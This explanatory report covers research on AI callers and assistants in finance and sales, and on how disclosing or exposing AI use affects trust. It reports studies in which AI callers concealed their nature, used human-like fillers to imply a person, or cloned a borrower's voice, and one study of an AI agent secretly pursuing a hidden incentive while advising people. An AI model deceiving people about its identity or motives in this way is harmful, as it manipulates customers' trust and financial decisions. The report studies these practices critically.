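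In other groups the chatbot used interjections such as "super" and "well", or fillers such as "that, uh", to sound more human. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points. About 85% of control drivers responded to the chatbot, and about 35% showed an intention to accept the load.

| What the chatbot did | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
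|---|---|---|
| Disclosed its identity | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Used interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Used fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Used both | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Used both and disclosed its identity | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure reduced responses but had no detectable effect on how many drivers wanted the load. The margin of error on the second result is about 3 points either way, which rules out a fall anywhere near as large as the one in Luo's experiment. Most drivers who dropped out after the disclosure would probably have turned the load down anyway. That makes sense because drivers who need a load have a reason to keep listening, and they knew they would discuss the money with somebody else.

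Xu and colleagues suggest that human-like speech may counteract the effect of disclosure. Their last group responded about as often as the control group, but the control chatbot used plainer speech. Among chatbots that used the same fillers and interjections, disclosure lowered the response rate by 5.5 points. So human-like speech roughly halved the disclosure penalty and made up for the rest by raising responses in general.

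The researchers think human-like speech works by increasing trust, because drivers gave more information to the chatbots that used it. In one sample call, a driver told the chatbot which province the truck was in, that it already had a load and where it was going. Sharing this meant accepting a small risk, which is one sense of trust. An "uh" from a chatbot also implies that the caller is human, since it sounds like a person stopping to think. A company can therefore meet a disclosure requirement in its first sentence and still suggest for the rest of the call that the caller is human.

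The platform has since adopted the human-like speech. Among 572 drivers who received chatbot calls both before and after the change, responses rose by 6.8 points and interest in the loads by 12.4. These gains are similar to those in the experiment, although there was no comparison group to rule out other causes.

### A game of trust with a cloned voice

In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022) measured trust directly with a laboratory game. They recruited 1,118 people in the United States and Canada. Each person decided whether to play with a partner who could either take some money and leave the player with nothing, or roll a die that gave both of them a good chance of a payoff. Opting in meant trusting the partner to roll. The partner was always software, and it always rolled the die.

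Some players received a message from the partner before deciding, usually a promise to roll. It came as text, in a standard computer voice, or in a clone of the player's own voice. The software made the clone from a consent statement the player had just read aloud over the phone. The researchers told some players, chosen at random, that their partner was automated.

About 75% of players opted in whether or not the researchers disclosed that the partner was automated. With 458 players in the disclosed groups and 660 in the others, the margin of error is about 5 points, so disclosure is unlikely to have caused a large drop. The highest rate, 89.5%, came from players who heard a clone of their own voice and knew that the partner was automated. That was significantly higher than the rate for the standard voice, though the evidence was weaker after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.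 In a follow-up with 666 people, players trusted a voice more when its pitch and other measurable features were closer to their own.

Schanke and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Luo's because players may have recognised a machine without being told. They made the voice clones from low-quality phone recordings, and the voices sounded rough. In the music-labelling experiments, too, labels mattered most when they corrected a mistaken belief. The stakes probably also mattered, since the players could lose only a small payment, whereas Luo's customers were taking on debt.

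Schanke and colleagues recommend that companies clone the customer's voice to offset the negative effects of compulsory disclosure. But the disclosure they describe tells customers that the partner is automated, not where its voice comes from. This is a risk in finance, because a rule that requires only the words "this is an AI" would let a lender announce an AI caller and then use a clone of the borrower's own voice to win the borrower's trust.

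### An experiment on overdue debts

Choi and colleagues studied calls about overdue debts, which people would rather not pay, instead of calls selling something they may want. They used data from a large Chinese online lender whose customers were mostly under 30 and usually paid 24% interest a year. The lender had used AI callers since 2018, alongside more than 2,000 human callers.

Choi and colleagues based one comparison, covering about a million debts, on the lender's own rules. The lender assigned nearly all overdue debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining to AI callers permanently, and passed larger debts to human callers by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a difference in repayment just above and just below the cut-off should come from the callers.

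Repayment is the share of the overdue amount recovered, with later payments discounted. At 30 days the lender had recovered about 73% just below the cut-off and 82% just above it. After a year the figures were about 83% and 87.5%. The gap was larger for borrowers with low credit scores, who probably needed persuasion more than a reminder. The comparison understates the difference between AI and human callers for the first few days, because AI callers also handled most of the debts just above the cut-off then.

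The two sides differed in whom the callers phoned as well as in voice. From day 6, human callers were more likely than AI callers to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. On day 10, the share of calls to these contacts was 16 percentage points higher just above the cut-off. Some of the money human callers recovered therefore came from social pressure that a borrower might reasonably resent.

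The other comparison was a randomised trial of 147,424 larger debts, all from borrowers who were late for the second time. AI callers handled half of the debts from day 2 to day 5, and then humans took over. Humans handled the other half throughout.

| Days overdue | Repaid, AI callers first | Repaid, human callers throughout | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
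| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

The human callers made up most of the shortfall within days, but after a year, borrowers who had heard from an AI caller for four days had still repaid about 1% less than the others. They were also more likely to miss later payments. The gap was 2.3 percentage points for the next payment (62.7% missed it, compared with 60.4% of the other group) and 1.3 points for the twelfth.

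Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start does lasting damage. Borrowers first called on a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those first called by someone new to the job repaid about 1 point less. Both gaps disappeared within days, which suggests that the AI calls did some particular harm to the relationship. The test isn't conclusive, because even the new human callers collected far more than the AI did, and a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same damage.

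The lender's lasting loss was small. On an average overdue amount of about 1,523 yuan, 0.7% is roughly 10 yuan, or $1.50, per debt. Saving the human callers' salaries reduces the loss to about 6 yuan. That figure excludes the cost of recruiting and training them, as well as the payments that borrowers missed later. A lender with many small debts could reasonably prefer AI callers even though they collect less.

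### Whether the borrowers knew

The AI caller in these trials never disclosed that it was an AI. In the sample scripts, it first checks the borrower's name, then gives the lender's name, the amount and the number of days overdue. When one borrower asked whether the caller was "a real human or a robot", the AI gave its usual reminder about credit records. In another call, the borrower's robot assistant answered, and the AI apologised and hung up.

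The lender didn't disclose that the caller was AI, but Choi and colleagues describe the synthetic voice as "easily recognized as not human", so most borrowers probably soon realised. The caller also had no name, unlike Anna. The trials are therefore best treated as evidence about AI that customers recognise, which is closer to the disclosed situation than to the other two. They can't show how borrowers would respond to a voice that passed for human, or how they would feel if they found out later.

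Recognising the AI voice didn't make borrowers hang up at once, as AI calls were about as likely as human calls to end within the first 10 seconds. In Luo's experiment, by contrast, some customers ended the call early once they knew they were talking to an AI. Unlike customers who turn down a sales offer, borrowers who hang up still owe the money and can expect another call.

The lender upgraded its AI caller five times during the study, mainly to help it understand speech better. The best upgrade raised repayment over the first five days by 3 points, but the human callers who took over then collected less because fewer easy cases remained. Borrowers who had spoken to the better version were no less likely to miss later payments.

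### Promises to a machine

Human and AI callers both tried to get the borrower to promise to pay, because people dislike breaking promises. Choi and colleagues compared the first call each borrower answered on day 2, when neither humans nor AI normally phoned emergency contacts.

| First answered call | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid the same day, after promising | 34% | 54% |
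| Paid the same day, without promising | 22% | 28% |

Borrowers made fewer promises to the AI and kept fewer of those they made. After adjusting for the month and the time of the call, borrowers were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day if they had promised a human they would, but only 13 points more likely if they had promised the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine because they don't think they owe it anything. They also cite earlier experiments in which people found it less unpleasant to do something wrong in front of a machine than in front of a person.

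The lender's human callers recorded a promise if the borrower agreed to pay by the end of the next day, while its AI recorded only promises to pay the same day. This should have lowered the share of promises to humans that were kept the same day, since some of those borrowers planned to pay the next day, but that share was still much higher than for promises to the AI.

A more serious problem is that borrowers chose whether to promise to pay, and a more skilled caller may get promises from different people. The human callers probably were more skilled. Their calls averaged 47 seconds, against 28 for the AI, and varied more in length, which suggests that they adapted to what borrowers told them. The AI did as well as humans at simple reminders, since about 5% of borrowers in each group paid within 15 minutes. The AI also waited longer between calls, but the researchers estimated that this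 explained less than 2 points of the 8.8-point gap on day 2.

To separate the effect of a caller's skill from the moral weight of a promise to a person, a lender would have to use one convincing AI voice for all borrowers and disclose it to a random half, as Luo's team did with sales calls. If Choi and colleagues are right, the borrowers who weren't told would make more promises and keep more of them. The lender would then be profiting from an obligation that borrowers felt towards a person who doesn't exist. This objection is stronger against an undisclosed AI debt collector than an undisclosed AI singer, because the false belief would influence what people do with money they may need for something else.

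### Feeling less judged

The same lack of moral weight may be a relief to people in debt. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reports a study in which participants in 11 European countries read one of two scripts. In both, someone who had bought Bluetooth headphones and then suffered a financial shock asked a collection agency for an instalment plan, which the agency granted. The agency's representative was human in one script and an AI assistant in the other.

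The estimated chance of feeling stigmatised was 19% with the human and 11% with the AI. Participants rated the human as fairer and more empathetic, as Luo's customers had, but they trusted the information about equally (85% human, 84% AI). Older participants felt more judged by the human and less judged by the AI than younger ones did, so the gap in stigma grew with age.

The scripts also made the human available only in business hours and after 10 minutes on hold, while the AI answered at any time within 10 seconds. The wait should have lowered the human's ratings, so the human's lead on fairness is probably real, but nobody can tell from this design how much of the difference in stigma came from the AI itself. The participants also took no calls and owed no money. They imagined asking for help and getting it, whereas the Chinese lender's AI refused extensions and told people without money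 to borrow from their families.

Still, the European result fits with the broken promises. If borrowers feel less judged by a machine, they have less reason to pay on time to avoid shame. Lenders lose money, but borrowers who can't pay may be better off. Somebody too embarrassed to phone a person might ask an AI for an instalment plan. An AI persona that passes for human would presumably remove this benefit. Unlike the sellers in the sales experiments, a lender that wanted people in difficulty to come forward would have a commercial reason to disclose.

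### Newer trials

Recent research on automated calls has turned to the choice of voice. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, ran five randomised field experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls and found no single best voice. Plain statements worked better than questions, and gentle or stern tones worked better than flirtatious ones. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. The results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the city and the day of the week. So giving a caller a woman's voice, as with Anna, doesn't reliably help. The findings suggest that companies will tailor voices to customers, so a borrower could hear a different "person" from the one a neighbour hears.

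*Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested AI sales agents on visitors to company websites. The agents disclosed early on that they were AI, so all the results are "net of honest disclosure". With no undisclosed group, the experiment can't update Luo's 79.7% figure, which the paper cites as the reason to expect disclosure to lower sales. It is more useful as an example of how to run such a trial responsibly. The researchers banned tactics such as false urgency and invented discounts, and auditors reviewed thousands of conversations without knowing which system had produced them. The researchers paused an agent on any site where it made unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of conversations, or where complaints rose above three times their previous level. A lender testing an AI caller could adopt the same limits.

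The wording of a disclosure may matter as much as its timing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in Britain in which a current language model argued for a policy in a text chat on behalf of a campaign. Some participants saw only an "AI-generated" label, while others saw a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. People may react differently to a voice that sells loans, but the distinction between disclosing AI and disclosing intent still applies, because a borrower who knows that Anna is an AI may not know that the lender designed her to get a promise by the end of the day.

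Choi and colleagues expect that people may soon be unable to tell AI callers from human ones, and predict that this will hurt human callers. People might then assume that every caller is an AI. If borrowers cooperate less because they believe the caller is an AI, and not because of how the caller sounds, they would cooperate less with humans too, even without a scandal to raise suspicion. A lender could test the prediction by telling a random half of its borrowers that some of its callers are AI, and then having human employees phone all the borrowers.

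## Named assistants at banks and at Klarna

The field experiments show that a lender can earn more by letting customers believe an AI is a person. But Bank of America and the payments company Klarna, which have the best-known assistants in consumer finance, advertise theirs as AI. Published complaints about such assistants are mostly about poor answers and difficulty reaching a human.

### Erica and other bank assistants

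Bank of America launched Erica in 2018, and customers use it mainly in the bank's app. Nearly 50 million people had used it by August 2025, according to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). Bank of America (2026) counted 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025. Users averaged about 34 interactions each, or roughly three a month, so most people probably use Erica for small, occasional tasks.

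Both announcements describe Erica as a virtual financial assistant that runs on AI, so the bank doesn't claim that Erica is a person. But customers don't read press announcements before they open an app, and they can't tell from the name what Erica is. The risk of confusion still seems small, because customers usually start the conversation and Erica has been well known for years. The risk would be much greater if Erica phoned customers unexpectedly.

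Bank of America has also given Erica some human manners, and reported in 2024 that Erica had sent birthday wishes to more than 7,000 customers and told jokes 49,000 times. These manners are milder than the "uh" of the Chinese freight company's chatbot, since a customer can enjoy a joke while knowing that it comes from software.

Other banks chose names that are harder to mistake for an employee's. The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* lists Capital One's Eno, Wells Fargo's Fargo and U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant alongside Erica. By then, all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, partly to save an estimated $0.70 per customer interaction. The CFPB estimated that about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022.

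Much of the industry still used rule-based chatbots at the time. These give preset answers to keywords or menu choices, so few customers would mistake one for a person, whatever its name. A generative assistant writes a new reply to each message and is much easier to mistake for a human. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 30 US banking executives for a 2026 study of contact centres. It found that 37% already used generative AI there and another 37% planned to start during the year. A harmless chatbot name could become misleading when a bank switches to generative AI.

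### Klarna's claims in 2024

Klarna is a Swedish company best known for "buy now, pay later" credit. In early 2024 it launched a customer service assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. Klarna gave it no human name and calls it an "AI assistant", which is clearer than "Erica" because customers can tell from the name that it is AI.

OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the assistant's results for its first month. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their business in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profits that year. Customers could still choose a live agent, as Chain Store Age reported at the launch.

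Klarna also found that customers were as satisfied with the assistant, which it openly called AI, as with human agents. This is limited evidence for disclosure, because it doesn't show that the assistant would have done as well with the same customers and problems. The two groups of customers probably had different problems. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, later gave "did I pay Klarna?" as a typical question for the assistant, while human agents presumably dealt with more of the difficult cases. Customers who disliked the AI could also switch to a human, and their scores may then have counted towards the human agents.

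Even so, the result suggests that disclosure may do less harm in customer service than in sales. A customer who wants to know whether a payment arrived can check the answer and has little to lose from talking to a machine. Customers in the Chinese loan experiment had to decide whether to take on debt.

### A human for anyone who wants one

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality". CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes the new promise to customers that "there will be always a human if you want". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that, to keep this promise, Klarna was testing an arrangement like Uber's, in which people log in and work remotely. Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna hired through outside firms.

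Many news outlets reported this as the failure of Klarna's AI. According to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, Siemiatkowski disagreed and said the company was giving AI more customer service work. Both accounts are partly right. Klarna did start investing in human service again, but customers had been able to reach a live agent since the launch, and the assistant's share of the work kept growing by the company's own measure.

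The sources for the later figures are Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025), Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* and Female Invest's *Klarna Had a Good Quarter. So Why Did the Stock Fall?*

| When | Full-time agents' work, by Klarna's estimate | Other figures from Klarna | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
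| Early 2024 | 700 | 2.3 million conversations in the first month | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | 800 | 1.3 million interactions a month | Crowdfund Insider |
| November 2025 | 853 | $60 million saved | Global Payroll Association |
| August 2026 | 1,000 | – | Female Invest |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. In 2024 each "agent" stood for about 3,300 conversations a month, and in 2025 for about 1,600 interactions. The assistant may have taken on longer and harder cases, or Klarna may have changed what it counts. The number of agents is a poor guide to how many customers the assistant helped and doesn't show how many of them wanted to talk to a person.

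In June 2025 Klarna also opened an "AI CEO Hotline", where customers could talk to an AI version of Siemiatkowski. This goes further than giving an assistant a human name, because it uses the identity of a real, well-known person. But Siemiatkowski consented, as Imogen Heap did to her voice clone, and the hotline's name includes "AI", so callers have little reason to think the chief executive himself will answer.

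Siemiatkowski explained the policy more fully on a podcast in February 2026. He expects AI to become the cheap service that everyone gets and human help to become a "VIP experience", CX Dive reports. He compared this to furniture, where mass production made people appreciate craftsmanship. Klarna was by then recruiting some agents from among its customers, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof", without giving a figure. He expects Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

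A VIP service is normally for a few people, which fits awkwardly with the 2025 promise to everyone. Siemiatkowski told the podcast that Klarna should offer a human connection to everyone who wants it, so the promise still stands. How useful it is depends on how easily customers can find a person and how long they wait. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* still describes the outside firms that supply human agents as "strategic" for its operations.

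On 17 November 2026 Klarna announced another assistant, for WhatsApp and iMessage, and opened a waiting list. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) calls it the "Klarna AI-assistant" and says it can find products and buy them. Its messages will appear in the same apps as messages from friends, so a name that identifies it as AI matters more there than in Klarna's own app.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

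Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed the job cuts that followed its rollout of an AI voice agent but kept the agent, although it is sometimes cited as having abandoned it. The agent, a "voice bot", answered and sorted incoming calls. In July 2025 the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reported the reversal on 21 August and still described the bot as in use. The bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant.

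People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports the bank's claim that the bot had cut calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and pointed to requests for overtime. Even the bank's figure was weak support for cutting 45 jobs, because it works out to about nine calls per person per working day, a light load for a call centre.

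The dispute was about jobs and workload, not about whether callers knew they were speaking to software. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* gives the bot's reported name as Bumblebee, which callers would be unlikely to mistake for an employee's. A bot that asks why someone is calling also resembles the automated phone menus callers already know.

### Whether a lender has passed off an AI as a person

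None of the deployments at Bank of America, Klarna or Commonwealth Bank is a documented case of a company passing off an AI as a human. The best-documented cases in finance are experiments by Luo's and Choi's teams, in which Chinese lenders phoned customers without saying that the caller was an AI. These experiments predate the much more convincing AI voices of 2025 and 2026. The argument that concealed AI damages trust in banks therefore rests mostly on experiments rather than scandals.

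The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that lenders are honest, since a persona that nobody detects goes unreported. Even a borrower who suspects one usually has no recording to show a journalist, and nothing like the Velvet Sundown's airbrushed photographs that strangers could examine.

A lawsuit against the clothing company Patagonia comes closer to showing that customers object to hidden AI. American Banker's *AI use in customer service faces legal challenges that could hit banks* reports that callers heard a standard warning that Patagonia might record the call for training. They later learned that software from another company, Talkdesk, was analysing the conversation and, they alleged, using it to train an AI model. They said they would not have called if they had known. The complaint was about privacy and consent, because the AI was analysing calls with human agents rather than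 posing as one. But many US banks use similar software, and a bank caught hiding an AI caller could expect customers to argue that they, too, would have acted differently if they had known.

### What bank customers complain about

The CFPB's 2023 report remains useful for the customers' own words, although the bureau has since moved its press statement on the subject to an archive. Six of the complaints that the CFPB quoted show how problems with chatbots develop:

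- A customer kept asking for a dispute over a charge, and one chat agent after another failed to open it.
- A chatbot repeated answers from a page of frequently asked questions that the customer had already found unhelpful.
- Someone who received a demand for a debt they said they didn't owe couldn't get past a request to log in, because they had no account.
- A virtual assistant sent a cardholder in circles on the day a payment was due, and the cardholder expected a late fee.
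- A customer whose money was on hold objected to chatting with "Bots" instead of a human.
- A mortgage applicant with a frozen credit report spent two weeks trying to reach a live representative.

None of these customers complained that they had mistaken software for a person. The fifth customer clearly knew it was software and objected to that, but complained mainly about the money. Most wanted a human because a human might have fixed the problem.

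The first complaint is less clear. The customer described chatting with "a third agent" and having no way to contact "a person who can actually resolve the situation", which could refer to either software or human agents. The CFPB used the complaint to illustrate the limits of chatbots, but it also criticised human representatives who follow rigid scripts. If the agents were software, this may have been concealed from the customer, who complained only about the service. Complaints can therefore undercount concealed AI even when the people affected do complain.

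Poor answers can also cost customers money. American Banker describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. A lender would probably find it just as hard to disown a promise to waive a late fee if it came from an assistant with a name and personality, such as Anna. The tribunal's ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, however.

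### Satisfaction in 2026

*AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks* (2026), by the research firm JD Power, is based on 18,028 responses from US bank and credit card customers, collected between January and March 2026. It reports that only 28% of people who use national banks' and card companies' apps use the virtual assistants. Their overall satisfaction with the app was 736 out of 1,000, 18 points higher than that of non-users. But they are also younger and more comfortable with technology than other customers, which could explain a gap that small.

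Satisfaction with the assistants fell sharply when people tried to solve a problem, dispute a charge or identify fraud. Jennifer White of JD Power blamed a lack of routes to human help, which can trap customers in "self-service loops that erode trust". A week later JD Power (2026) reported the same pattern in Canada, where assistants handled simple transactions but struggled with complex issues. Banks had much better technology by 2026, but these descriptions closely match the CFPB's from three years earlier. An assistant with better language skills still can't resolve a disputed charge if it has no authority to refund it.

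These studies can't show whether customers would object to concealed AI. JD Power's satisfaction score combines ratings of information, tools, system performance and design, but it doesn't measure whether customers knew they were talking to an AI. People who choose to open a virtual assistant usually know that it is one.

Deloitte's survey also included 100 US bank customers. About 70% had used self-service in the past year, and only a quarter of those said it resolved at least half of their issues without a human agent. That quarter is fewer than 20 people, so the true share could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Customers associated AI with round-the-clock service (61%) and speed (40%), but far fewer associated it with accuracy. Deloitte, which advises banks on their contact centres, found that executives rated their own banks' transparency much higher than customers did. It is not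 clear whether customers were thinking of AI when they gave that rating.

Unhappy customers may also leave without complaining, and complaint data would miss them whether they left because of a wrong answer or because they felt deceived. In the same survey, 31% said they had stopped doing business with a bank after repeated bad experiences with its contact centre. Switching is easy for many Americans because the average retail bank customer now has deposit accounts at three institutions, according to JD Power's *Warning Signs Flash for U.S. Retail Bank Customer Satisfaction* (2026).

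A bank could find out more by asking customers after each chat whether they thought they were talking to a person, then tracking who closed an account. Klarna already sorts every complaint by main cause and compiles monthly reports. If it counted complaints from AI and human conversations separately, it could see whether customers complained about the AI because of wrong answers, the wait for a person, or not knowing whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

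### Why access to a person is also a form of disclosure

Customers who see a button offering a human agent can infer that they aren't talking to one yet, so reliable access to a person both addresses the most common complaint and discloses the AI when the customer can act on it. A notice that says only "this is an AI assistant" is less useful to someone with a frozen account and nobody else to ask. Some laws now require companies to provide human contact, but even without them a bank has a commercial reason to offer it if customers with serious problems would otherwise leave.

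The promise that "there will always be a human" works only if the person at the other end is real, and a customer who presses the button has no way to check. If Siemiatkowski is right that human contact will become a luxury, companies will gain more by faking it. A lender could use a plainly labelled chatbot for simple questions and connect anyone who asked for a person to a convincing AI called Anna. This would be a worse deception than letting a caller assume that Anna was human, because the customer would have explicitly refused an AI.

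## Disclosure compared with being found out: the Schilke and Reimann experiments

A seller deciding whether to disclose an AI persona has to weigh what it might lose by disclosing against what it might lose by being found out. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, compared disclosure with exposure in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In all thirteen of their experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use.

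### Designers, investment firms and professors

Participants judged many kinds of people and organisations, and two of the comparisons resemble selling music or financial services. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use, and that investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' adverts disclosed AI use.

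These figures are ratings, and a client who rates a designer 20% lower may still hire that designer, so they aren't comparable with the fall of almost 80% in loan renewals that Luo's team measured. The investors were reacting to how a firm made its adverts. They might react more strongly to learning that AI managed their money, or that the adviser who phoned them wasn't a real person.

Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Glessmer (2025), a lecturer who published notes on Schilke and Reimann's paper, adds that students also trusted this professor less than one who had used a teaching assistant, so delegating the grading doesn't fully explain the lower trust.

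### Why honesty lowered trust

Schilke and Reimann explain the fall in trust through legitimacy, the perception that someone's actions are proper for the setting. People still expect human effort in writing, judging and creative work. Those who disclose AI use draw attention to the fact that they didn't meet that expectation, while those who say nothing appear to have met it.

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divide legitimacy into three perceptions: typicality (whether the person works in the usual way), commitment (whether they put in effort) and authenticity (whether the work sincerely reflects their own judgement). They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Seventy-six thought something about this was inappropriate and explained why. One worried that "someone would assume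 they are talking to a real person", which is the usual objection to an AI persona, although the scenario didn't include one.

The answers about morality were mostly about authenticity, which isn't surprising because the question had defined morality partly as being sincere. The experiment that followed is better evidence. Ninety-four participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw no mention of AI. Average trust was 2.38 in the first group, 15% lower than the 2.81 in the second.

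The estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negligible or large. A second experiment found the same pattern. Many people would also think a manager should dismiss somebody personally, so the penalty for a routine email might be smaller.

The results fit the idea that AI use first seems unusual, which then leads people to doubt the director's commitment and authenticity. But Schilke and Reimann measured these perceptions without varying them separately, so they can't show which came first. If AI use seeming unusual does come first, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. That may already have happened with bank chatbots like Erica, which customers have used for years. It seems less likely to happen soon with singers, because listeners who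 want a song to express somebody's life would still find an AI singer inauthentic.

### Softer wording and compulsory disclosure

Schilke and Reimann tried to soften the disclosure by stating that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell each time. Their EGADE article, *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, reports that describing AI as "just a tool" did not prevent the fall either. More detail may make the loss of trust worse. In an experiment with 40 news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a detailed notice about AI lowered trust but a one-line notice did not.

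Disclosure also reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory, so a lender that tells borrowers about an AI caller because the law requires it may still lose some of their trust. Trust fell less among participants who had positive attitudes to technology or thought AI was accurate, but familiarity with AI made no difference. In Luo's study, by contrast, customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly to a disclosed chatbot.

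Disclosure lowered trust in the person even among people who already knew that AI was involved. In the music experiments, by contrast, labels seemed to matter little to listeners who had already guessed. The results may differ because a colleague's admission, unlike a label on a song, may lead people to think about whether the colleague should have used AI, even if they already knew about it.

Schilke and Reimann also found that participants trusted a person who used AI for a task less than an AI that did it alone. They attribute this to confusion about what the person contributed. A bank might therefore lose less trust by using an openly artificial assistant than by having an employee admit that AI wrote the advice.

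### When somebody else reveals it

One of the last five experiments compared people who disclosed their own AI use with people whom a third party exposed. Schilke gave an AI detector as an example of how the third party might find out. People who neither disclosed nor were exposed were trusted most, those who disclosed were trusted less, and those who were exposed were trusted least.

Participants knew that both the disclosers and the exposed people had used AI, so the additional loss of trust must come from how participants found out. The obvious explanation is that exposure suggests dishonesty, which lowers perceived integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it.

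An accusation from a third party may also make the AI use seem more extensive or serious than a calm admission does. A researcher could test this by adding a group in which a third party reports AI use that the person had already disclosed. If trust fell as far in that group as it does when a third party exposes undisclosed use, the source of the report would matter more than the concealment.

In their abstract and public summaries, Schilke and Reimann report that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, but they don't give the size of the difference. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) concludes that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". That comparison alone doesn't establish this, because the better policy also depends on how likely exposure is.

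### From people who use AI to people who don't exist

The participants judged descriptions of real people who had used AI, so after the exposure there was still a designer or professor who could lose their trust. An AI persona is not a real person, so only the seller can lose trust. This makes the result easier to apply to a lender, which has a name and a licence, than to an anonymous music producer.

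Concealment is also less serious in these experiments than in most persona cases. A designer who doesn't mention using AI omits a fact, whereas the producer of an AI singer invents a name, a face and a past. This suggests that exposing a persona would damage trust more than exposure did in the experiments.

A longer relationship could increase or reduce the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann caution in their 2026 paper that they studied first impressions of strangers. A fan who has followed a singer for a year has more reason to feel betrayed than someone who read about a designer two minutes earlier, but the fan also has a year's evidence that the songs are good.

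A closer test would let people form a relationship first. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, came close to this. Participants chatted on WhatsApp with partners, one of whom was an AI. The researchers measured trust before revealing the AI, then asked participants whether knowing would have changed their responses. The scores therefore show how much trust an undisclosed persona can gain, but not how much it loses when exposed. Repeating the same trust questions after the reveal would have measured that loss.

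*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) did measure trust after a reveal, although its AI agent hid a motive rather than its identity. The agent gave advice while secretly pursuing its own incentive. An interface exposed the manipulation to one group during the experiment, and a second group learned of it only at the end. Before that final reveal, the first group rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, and the second group rated them at 5.02.

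After everyone knew, the late learners' ratings fell more sharply than the warned group's on three of the five questions about the advice, but remained higher on all five. If personas work the same way, an exposed seller could keep some of the trust gained by deception, which weakens the case for honesty as a commercial strategy.

Both groups also trusted AI in general less at the end of the study than at the start. It looks like distrust of one dishonest agent spread to others, but no group talked to an honest agent for comparison. Answering the same questions twice in a study about manipulation might lower trust anyway.

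### Supporting and contrary results

Other researchers have found a similar penalty, including in music. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment in which all participants heard the same short piece from a video game soundtrack. Some believed that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others believed that a first-year music student had. When the description mentioned collaboration with AI, both composers' reputations suffered, although participants assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had.

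In a second experiment, Carnevale and colleagues described a creative employee at an advertising agency. Disclosing AI use harmed the employee's reputation, but denying it earned no more credit than saying nothing. A seller who denies using AI thus gains little over one who stays silent, and is presumably worse off if exposed. Honest human musicians may likewise get no reward for declaring that they don't use AI.

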